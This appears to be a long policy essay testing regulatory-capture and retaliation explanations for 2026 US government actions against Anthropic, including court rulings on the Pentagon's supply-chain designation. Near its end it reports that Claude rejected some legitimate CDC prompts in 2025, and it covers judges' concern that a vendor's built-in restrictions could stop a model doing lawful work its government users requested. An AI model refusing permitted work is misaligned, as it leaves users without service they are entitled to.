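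Political donations are an unlikely reason for the reversal. Anthropic made its second $20 million gift about three weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls. The first went to a group that wants more AI regulation, so it probably didn't please an administration that opposed such regulation when it took office.

### What the records cannot show

Jassy's call might never have appeared in a lobbying report, even if it was lobbying in the ordinary sense. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months, which few chief executives do. The Act also exempts written information that a company provides in response to an official's specific request. If the government did request Amazon's feedback on Fable, a written report in reply might not have counted as a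 lobbying contact.

Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sit on a White House advisory council, according to Issue One. Their companies' lobbying reports do not have to include what they tell officials there. Influence through shared staff and a common outlook leaves even fewer records.

Nonprofits hide the sources of some of the money. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, does not disclose its donors, and Public First Action does not have to. David Sacks, who publicly defended the June order, backs another such group, Innovation Council Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back or oppose. A presidential adviser would then be using outside money to influence Congress, the reverse of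 what people usually mean by lobbying.

Even with complete disclosure, a search of the filings would turn up a suspicious payment behind any decision the government might have made. Nearly everyone with an interest in these decisions hires lobbyists and makes donations, whether they gain or lose. Amazon gave to the inauguration, and so did Google, which is also an investor in Anthropic. OpenAI's executives gave far more than either, yet the company still had to delay a model. Among the 324 lobbyists whom the six leading companies paid between April and June, Issue One counted 31 who work for firms that represent several of the companies at once.

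## Testing the regulatory capture explanation

Regulatory capture is a lasting bias in policy toward an industry's interests, though people often use the term to mean successful lobbying. Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials, and it can fail or even help the public. An industry that wins one exemption by lobbying but loses everything else has not captured its regulator. An industry can also capture an agency with very little lobbying if the officials used to work for it, hope to work for it again, or share its views.

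### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites this line as the seminal statement of the idea. Stigler wrote that a firm might want the state to provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, limit substitute products, and help fix prices.

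One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them. Stigler found higher limits in states where more farmers had trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The limits varied with the strength of the interested groups as well as the quality of the roads.

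An industry can prevail over a much larger public because its gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule gives three companies $100 million each and costs 100 million consumers $3 each. The totals are equal, but each company will lobby for the rule and hardly any consumers will oppose it. Dickinson argues that this makes laws aimed at particular technologies likely to entrench the biggest firms, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm. These incentives are a reason to expect capture, but they don't prove that it has happened in a given case.

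Bruce Yandle, another economist, added the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. Some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the two groups did not need to work together. In AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers would be companies that gain when the government restricts their competitors.

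The Baptists can be right under Yandle's theory, so a better clue to the bootleggers' influence is a detail of the rule that the moral argument does not require. In the late 1970s, American regulators made new coal power plants install equipment to remove sulphur, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a strict rule, and eastern mines that produced high-sulphur coal kept customers who might otherwise have switched to cleaner western coal.

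### What someone has to prove

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). On their definition, regulation is captured when the industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge
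- show that policy departed from it in the industry's favour
- show that the industry meant to cause this departure and did something that plausibly caused it.

A rule that a company likes is not enough to show regulatory capture. Tran and colleagues, who studied public comments on AI, cite Carpenter for the same warning.

Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules it faces instead of using them to keep others out. The distinction is useful in AI because some critics accuse companies of wanting too much regulation and others of wanting too little.

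The public interest is the hardest part to establish, because people disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. Strict rules that help a large company still serve the public if the danger is great, but they look like protection from competition if it is small. Many arguments about capture in AI are therefore arguments about the danger, and evidence about lobbying money or meetings with officials will not settle them.

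### The opposing accusations

David Sacks, the president's adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes the post and the reply from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

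Others have made the accusation against Sacks himself. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks, a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune from technology companies, was advising the government on technology. On this view, officials with investments or careers in the industry serve firms that want no rules.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a third accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that companies use safety work, such as evaluations and techniques for controlling models' behaviour, to prevent regulation by steering officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Sacks, by contrast, says safety talk produces too much regulation. Both could be right about different companies, or about one company at different times.

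### Research on capture in AI policy

Before the government restricted any frontier model, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9).

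These interviews show what informed people worried about in 2024, not how often capture occurred. Few of the experts' worries resemble Sacks's, but this is weak evidence against his accusation because the sample was small and the policy they were discussing has since changed greatly.

AI policy is probably more exposed to capture than most fields. Tran and colleagues explain that regulators depend on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. Critics they cite add that companies control much of the data and computing power researchers need, and fund some of the research. Officials who want a second opinion may therefore end up consulting researchers funded by the industry.

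Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material in public comments, but their method has three limits. They included only requests for comment that led to a government response, excluded 10,452 short submissions (most of them from individuals), and measured what officials received but not how they used it.

Less formal contact is harder to count. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. A trip like this gives an industry a chance to shape how aides think about a bill before they write it, which is what Wei's experts meant by agenda-setting. To show capture, a researcher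 would still need to find the industry's preferences in the bill and rule out other reasons for them.

### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed what he called an "early outline" of federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles. The details in the table come from Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, and from *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

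| Principle | What developers would face | Who would probably lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | Smaller covered developers, because much of the cost is fixed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties, and a government power to block a release or a training run | Whoever has the most dangerous model |
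| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's | Smaller covered developers |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one | The developer with the strongest model |
| Pacing | No progress past set capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Developers with weak safeguards, and probably those that publish their models |

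Sacks replied that this was regulatory capture. His reason, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, was that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

The argument about fixed costs is sound but incomplete. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn (2026) cites in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be about 0.015% of that revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earned $50 million a year.

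That startup would pay nothing, however, under the terms Anthropic proposed in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used, by developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. At the revenue threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue. The smallest covered companies would still be at a disadvantage, but Sacks's "long tail" would mostly be exempt.

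A bill based on the November outline could drop these thresholds, which would make Sacks's case much stronger. Even if it kept them, they would not completely disprove his point, because they protect tiny startups that are no threat to Anthropic. The rules would still cover a new developer that had raised billions and was spending $1.2 billion a year on research, even if it had no customers yet, and that company might be a threat. It could afford the audits, but a government block or a long wait for approval would hurt it more than Anthropic, which could rely on sales of its existing models in the meantime.

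The principles would bind Anthropic too, and two of them could hurt it a lot. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as the company winning the AI race. If so, it has the most to gain from using its newest model to build the next, and the speed limit would reduce that gain. Parekh reports that Anthropic already voluntarily observes a 14-day version of the wait, so the law would require a wait several times longer.

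But a leader can benefit from slowing everyone down. A challenger that made a breakthrough would also have to wait, which would give Anthropic time to respond. Safeguard thresholds would favour the companies that had invested most in safeguards, and Anthropic would expect to be one of them. Neither effect is much evidence of motive. A company that sincerely feared unsafe models would propose the same thresholds as one that wanted to exploit its lead in safety, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

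Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most difficult case for Amodei. A developer that has published a model cannot monitor its users or take it back, so a rule requiring strong safeguards could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable ones. According to Kahn, Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Sacks can fairly ask how much room those rules would leave at the frontier. Exempting open models would make the plan look less self-serving, but users can remove those models' safeguards.

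Kahn's broader reply to Sacks is that large restaurant chains comply more easily with food safety rules than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, Sacks has identified a benefit to large firms but has not shown a departure from the public interest. Sacks's other objections include that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. These objections, if correct, would make the plan a bad one without making it regulatory capture.

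Two other features of the November plan count against Sacks's reading. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually pass stricter rules. Amodei also says that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company seeking regulation for its own benefit would normally want one national rule and protection from lawsuits.

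### The draft bill

Six weeks earlier, on October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

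*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Both bills would make developers hire outside evaluators and would override several state laws on frontier AI. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department. The draft would require the court to consider the harm to the developer from blocking the model, but not the harm from leaving the model alone.

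This is poor evidence for Sacks's version of capture, because weak evaluations and a high bar for blocking models would not keep many competitors out. It is better evidence of attempted corrosive capture. In June, Anthropic had said that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, and that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law replacing it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft did not provide for those standards, and critics argued that it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

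Part of the draft has an innocent explanation. Commerce had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June with a letter that gave hardly any reasons, so the company had good cause to want a judge involved. Hashim accepts that the draft looks like the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. That motive explains the court procedure well, but not why evaluators should certify themselves.

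An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a statement of the company's June framework. After the backlash, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Amodei's November essay was tougher than the draft, particularly on state laws and the power to stop training. A private draft is usually a better guide to what a company wants than a public essay, because lawmakers might enact the draft. But Amodei, the chief executive, wrote the essay after the draft, so it may reflect a real change of position, or at least a lesson learned from the criticism.

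Congress has not passed the draft, the FRONTIER Act or Amodei's proposals, so while the draft can show what Anthropic tried to get, it can't show that the company captured policy.

### Why the supposed captor was restricted

On June 10, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Two days later, the government restricted Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had already spent months trying to exclude the company from military work. Both actions are evidence against the claim that Anthropic had captured federal AI policy.

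Commerce's order can hardly be called the blocking power Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's June framework called for safeguards against misuse of that power, but Commerce's letter came without a published test or an explanation, and Anthropic worked to get it withdrawn. Such an order is very unlikely if policy serves Anthropic and much more likely if it does not. Of all the evidence for or against Sacks's accusation, this order is the strongest, and it counts against the accusation.

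Anthropic had little success with legislation either. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, there were no new laws. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had run into "political intransigence". Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders.

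Some versions of the accusation could still be true. For example, Anthropic may have attempted regulatory capture and failed. That would affect how far to trust its proposals, but it could not explain what the government did.

Anthropic may also have succeeded as a Baptist, making the moral case for regulation, without profiting from it as a bootlegger. Its warnings about Mythos plausibly helped persuade officials that such models were dangerous, and that belief then helped lead to the June order against Anthropic itself. This would be influence but not capture, because policy did not move in Anthropic's favour.

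A third possibility is that the leading developers benefit as a group. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours in September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace. Each has the resources to negotiate with the White House over every release, and a newcomer might not. If case-by-case approval became permanent, it could therefore protect all four, even though each complained when its own turn came. So far, though, the burden seems to fall mainly on the leaders. The White House's review framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, which leaves out most newcomers and every open-weight developer. This version of the capture explanation would become more convincing if officials extended the reviews to smaller companies while clearing the leaders' models quickly.

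Another possibility is that policy serves Anthropic's rivals. Taken alone, the June order would fit this explanation, but two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. How officials treated the two companies over a longer period is better evidence than either decision.

### Officials' investments and careers

Federal law bars executive branch employees from taking part in particular matters that affect their own financial interests. The government can grant an official a waiver if it decides that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. The White House granted Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

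In November 2025, The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's finances, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*. The newspaper counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

The waivers show that Sacks had a conflict serious enough to need permission, but not that it changed his advice. Venture capitalists tend to invest in things they believe in, so someone who thinks AI will do enormous good and that rules will get in the way is likely both to own AI companies and to oppose regulating them. Sacks's advice would look much the same whether his investments shaped his views or followed from them.

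Other officials came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at the AI company Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump appointed to advise on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later funded the main political network opposed to strict state AI laws. Anthropic also has ties to government, having hired Tarun Chhabra, who was a national security official under President Biden.

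The Trichordist's *NYT*, a blog post about the Times investigation, argues that the problem is structural. It says Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, boasted of writing Biden's executive order on AI, and predicts that the next administration will install another billionaire with the same incentives. But Trump revoked that order on his first day. If advisers from the industry helped shape both policies, their background alone does not predict which policy a government will choose.

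The case for corrosive capture is still serious. The administration opposed AI regulation from the start, and Parekh recounts that the president signed an order to curtail state AI laws, though Congress had not passed a federal law to replace them. Firms opposed to regulation wanted this outcome, and some of their former partners and investors were in a position to help bring it about. But evidence that these ties caused it is missing. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order during his campaign, before any of these advisers took office, and many Republicans with no AI investments oppose the same rules.

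The June order is much harder to explain this way. Officials serving firms that wanted no rules would not have chosen the harshest restriction any American developer had faced. Sacks defended the order publicly, but the officials reporters placed in the June 12 meeting about Fable were Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles, and Lutnick signed the letter. Linking Sacks's investments to the order would require evidence that he took part in the decision and, at the time, held a stake in a company that would gain from it. Hundreds of stakes in ordinary AI businesses would not be enough, because many such businesses build their products on frontier models, and those that used Fable lost it along with everyone else.

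### Safety work as a substitute for rules

Yew and Judge's accusation applies most easily to the White House accord of September 29, in which the leading developers agreed to police themselves. The accord imposed no enforceable duties, and it let both the companies and the administration say they had acted. The accusation also fits Anthropic's draft bill, with its self-certified evaluators, and an essay that OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI's essay called for shared limits on AI's abilities but, according to Parekh, named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

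The end of the June order also partly fits the capture explanation, since Commerce gave up a binding licence requirement and accepted promises instead. But Commerce might have done so simply because Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. Commerce can also reimpose the licence, which gives the promises more force than the September accord has.

Amodei's November plan fits the regulatory capture explanation least well, because he asked Congress for a power to stop his own company's training runs. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules would have little reason to ask for that unless it was confident that Congress would refuse. Congress had passed nothing in eleven weeks, so the company could reasonably have expected a refusal. The request is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if a vote were close.

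## Testing for retaliation: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Retaliation is hard to test for because officials rarely write down that they are punishing someone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers unusually good evidence because Anthropic sued and the government had to show judges its file. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington reviewed a closely related decision and found that officials had not unlawfully punished the company for its speech.

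### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits caused little trouble for about two years. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon added an agreement worth up to $200 million.

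That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Amodei refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare for a technical reason, telling the Pentagon that it was not yet reliable enough given the harm a mistake could cause. He refused its use for surveillance mainly on legal grounds, arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also made his case publicly in a long essay in January and an interview with the New York Times in February.

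The two sides also fell out after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

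Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

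Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company, and he barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

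On Monday, March 2, one business day after February 27, Michael wrote a four-page justification. Hegseth signed formal determinations the next day under both supply chain statutes, sections 3252 and 4713. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How the courts test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for protected speech, but it does not oblige them to keep buying from a company whose terms they reject. Judges therefore need a way to separate the two motives. Lin followed a four-step test from earlier cases:

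1. The company shows that it engaged in protected speech.
2. It shows that the government did something that would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. It shows that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in what the government did.
4. The government then has to show that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The third step is to determine whether the speech was one of the government's real motives, and the fourth is whether it was a but-for cause. It is not enough for the government to show that it *could* have acted on other grounds.

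The government has to prove what officials would have done about a company that refused quietly, so it loses if the evidence is too mixed to tell. That rule is a sensible way to protect speech, but someone who only wants to know what happened doesn't have to adopt it. Lin didn't think the case was close, though. She ruled by summary judgment, without a trial, which a judge may do only if there is no real dispute about the facts that matter.

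The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, said a retaliation claim requires proof that the plaintiff's speech was protected, that the government took a materially adverse action, and that the speech caused the action. It decided that Anthropic had not proved causation, so the government did not have to prove what it would have done had Anthropic not spoken.

Both versions are narrower than the retaliation explanation, because an official who punishes a company purely for refusing a contract term is retaliating in the ordinary sense, even if the company has no free speech claim.

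### The San Francisco ruling

Lin ruled on the two posts of February 27 together with the designation under section 3252. That statute bars court review when the secretary limits disclosure of the reasons, but here the government had filed its entire record on the public docket. Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims and most of the others. It lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

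Michael's memo is the strongest evidence that speech was a motive. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat during the talks, partly because Anthropic had used them for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But he also cited the contract restrictions and the questioned military operation, so the memo doesn't show that speech was the only motive or the decisive one.

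Michael's other complaint was that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but the Pentagon understandably did not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

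Lin also relied on the order of events. Hegseth announced the designation before anyone had written the analysis. Almost every document supporting it dates from March 2 or 3, or from the later litigation. The exception is a contractor's report of February 26, in which Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks. Before that week, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic.

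The government then failed to defend its technical case. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot access it, shut it down or see what users type, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it. The government offered no evidence against this. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but by March 24 he was discussing only the risk from updates.

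Lin treated this change as a sign of pretext. Officials who sincerely misunderstood the technology might also have changed their argument once corrected. But Pentagon officials could have avoided such a mistake by asking Anthropic before designating it, and they showed little interest in doing so.

The procedural failures also suggest retaliation. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations still require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

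Finally, Lin found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael was trying to sign a contract with the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use it.

At the fourth step, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the restrictions had existed for two years without harming trust, and that officials first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. She also noted that government lawyers now feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause on February 27 would not have saved the company.

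That last inference is weak. On February 24, Hegseth had said Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and on March 4 Michael was still seeking an agreement. The lawyers may have stressed sabotage because section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage or something similar.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Section 4713 has its own route to court. A company must file its challenge in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict to spare one company a financial loss.

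On September 25, the same panel upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces the core of their reasoning. The judges noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In their view, the argument over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

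In one known case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin gave the incident little weight because nobody had suggested malice and the military used a different version. But it shows that the way a supplier trains its model can block legitimate government work without anyone intending harm.

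Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic's intentions could be good, but wrote that the definition in section 4713 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not reassure them, because the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them. In their view, Hegseth could therefore make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

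The majority also rejected the due process claim. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19 and considered the company's response, and that Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. The majority therefore concluded that any failure to give earlier notice had done no harm.

This is the government's strongest argument, and it holds even if Anthropic is entirely honest. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will do the job. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a similar argument about suppliers that reserve control over lawful military uses. Some of the Pentagon's critics saw the problem too. Lawfare, an online journal of security law, said early in the dispute that the government's actions had serious legal problems, but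 accepted that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability.

But much of this applies to every AI company. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao worried that Claude was unpredictable and opaque, but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that other companies' models are opaque too. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in its insistence on the two restrictions and in the distrust that followed. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

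Katsas based his finding about motive mainly on timing, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the company finally refused the clause. Katsas gave Hegseth's insults little weight because Hegseth repeatedly addressed the refusal in the same post.

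The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not cause the exclusion. It is less helpful for judging the role of Amodei's February 26 statement, which was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the punishment the next day could have been a response to either.

Hegseth's ultimatum gives Katsas better support. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, and Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting the clause. Lin could reply that the dispute had by then been in the press for weeks. Even so, if Hegseth's main aim had been to silence a critic, he would more naturally have demanded silence than a contract term.

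### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include any control over how the product works. Henderson objected that, on this reading, turning a doorknob manipulates it. She interpreted the word in light of the others in the list, and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

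On her reading, Congress was not targeting a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

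Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that the dissenting judge argued Anthropic met the statutory definition. The passages of her dissent reproduced in Reason show the error. She did not reach the First Amendment question, so she did not endorse Lin's view of the motive.

### Why the courts disagreed

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts under review | Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
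| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | The same kinds of act, or to "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Does it matter why the supplier acts? | Yes | No |
| Finding on the risk | No reasonable basis to suspect sabotage | Ample support for a covered risk |
| Finding on motive | Speech was a substantial motive, and the government did not show it would have acted anyway | The refused contract term was the cause, and speech was not |

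The findings on risk are compatible because the statutes define risk differently. Anthropic might not be a saboteur but might still train Claude in ways that make it unsuitable for some military work. Katsas and Rao wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

Michael's "very close" email and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act are strong evidence against the sabotage claim but weak evidence against a concern about reliability. The email makes little sense if Michael thought Anthropic might sabotage Claude, because no contract would stop a saboteur. If he was worried about the two restrictions, he had good reason to keep negotiating, since an agreement would have removed them. Hegseth's threat also fits that worry, because using the Act would have given him Claude without restrictions.

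The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed a ban covering the whole government and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from military contractors' private business. Neither was necessary to keep Claude out of weapons or command systems. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, stopped using Anthropic's products under Trump's order, although its work on mortgages has nothing to do with a commander's need for a reliable model. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure with a more plausible security justification.

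Some of the conflict remains. Michael's memo and Hegseth's post were part of the background to both designations, but the judges read them differently. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean that Anthropic had put public pressure on the Pentagon, while Katsas took the post to be about who would control military operations. Lin also treated the company's explanation of its limits as part of its protected speech, whereas Katsas separated the company's advocacy from its refusal.

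The posts were decisive against only one of the two designations. Lawfare thought Hegseth's statements might have doomed the government's case before it began. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) drew a similar lesson from Lin's ruling. Eight days later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation despite the same posts.

Katsas makes the better case that Anthropic's refusal started the dispute, but Lin is more convincing about how far officials went. Michael's memo shows that officials' anger about publicity was a factor in the decision. Neither court could compare Anthropic with a company that had refused quietly, so it remains uncertain whether officials would have gone as far against one.

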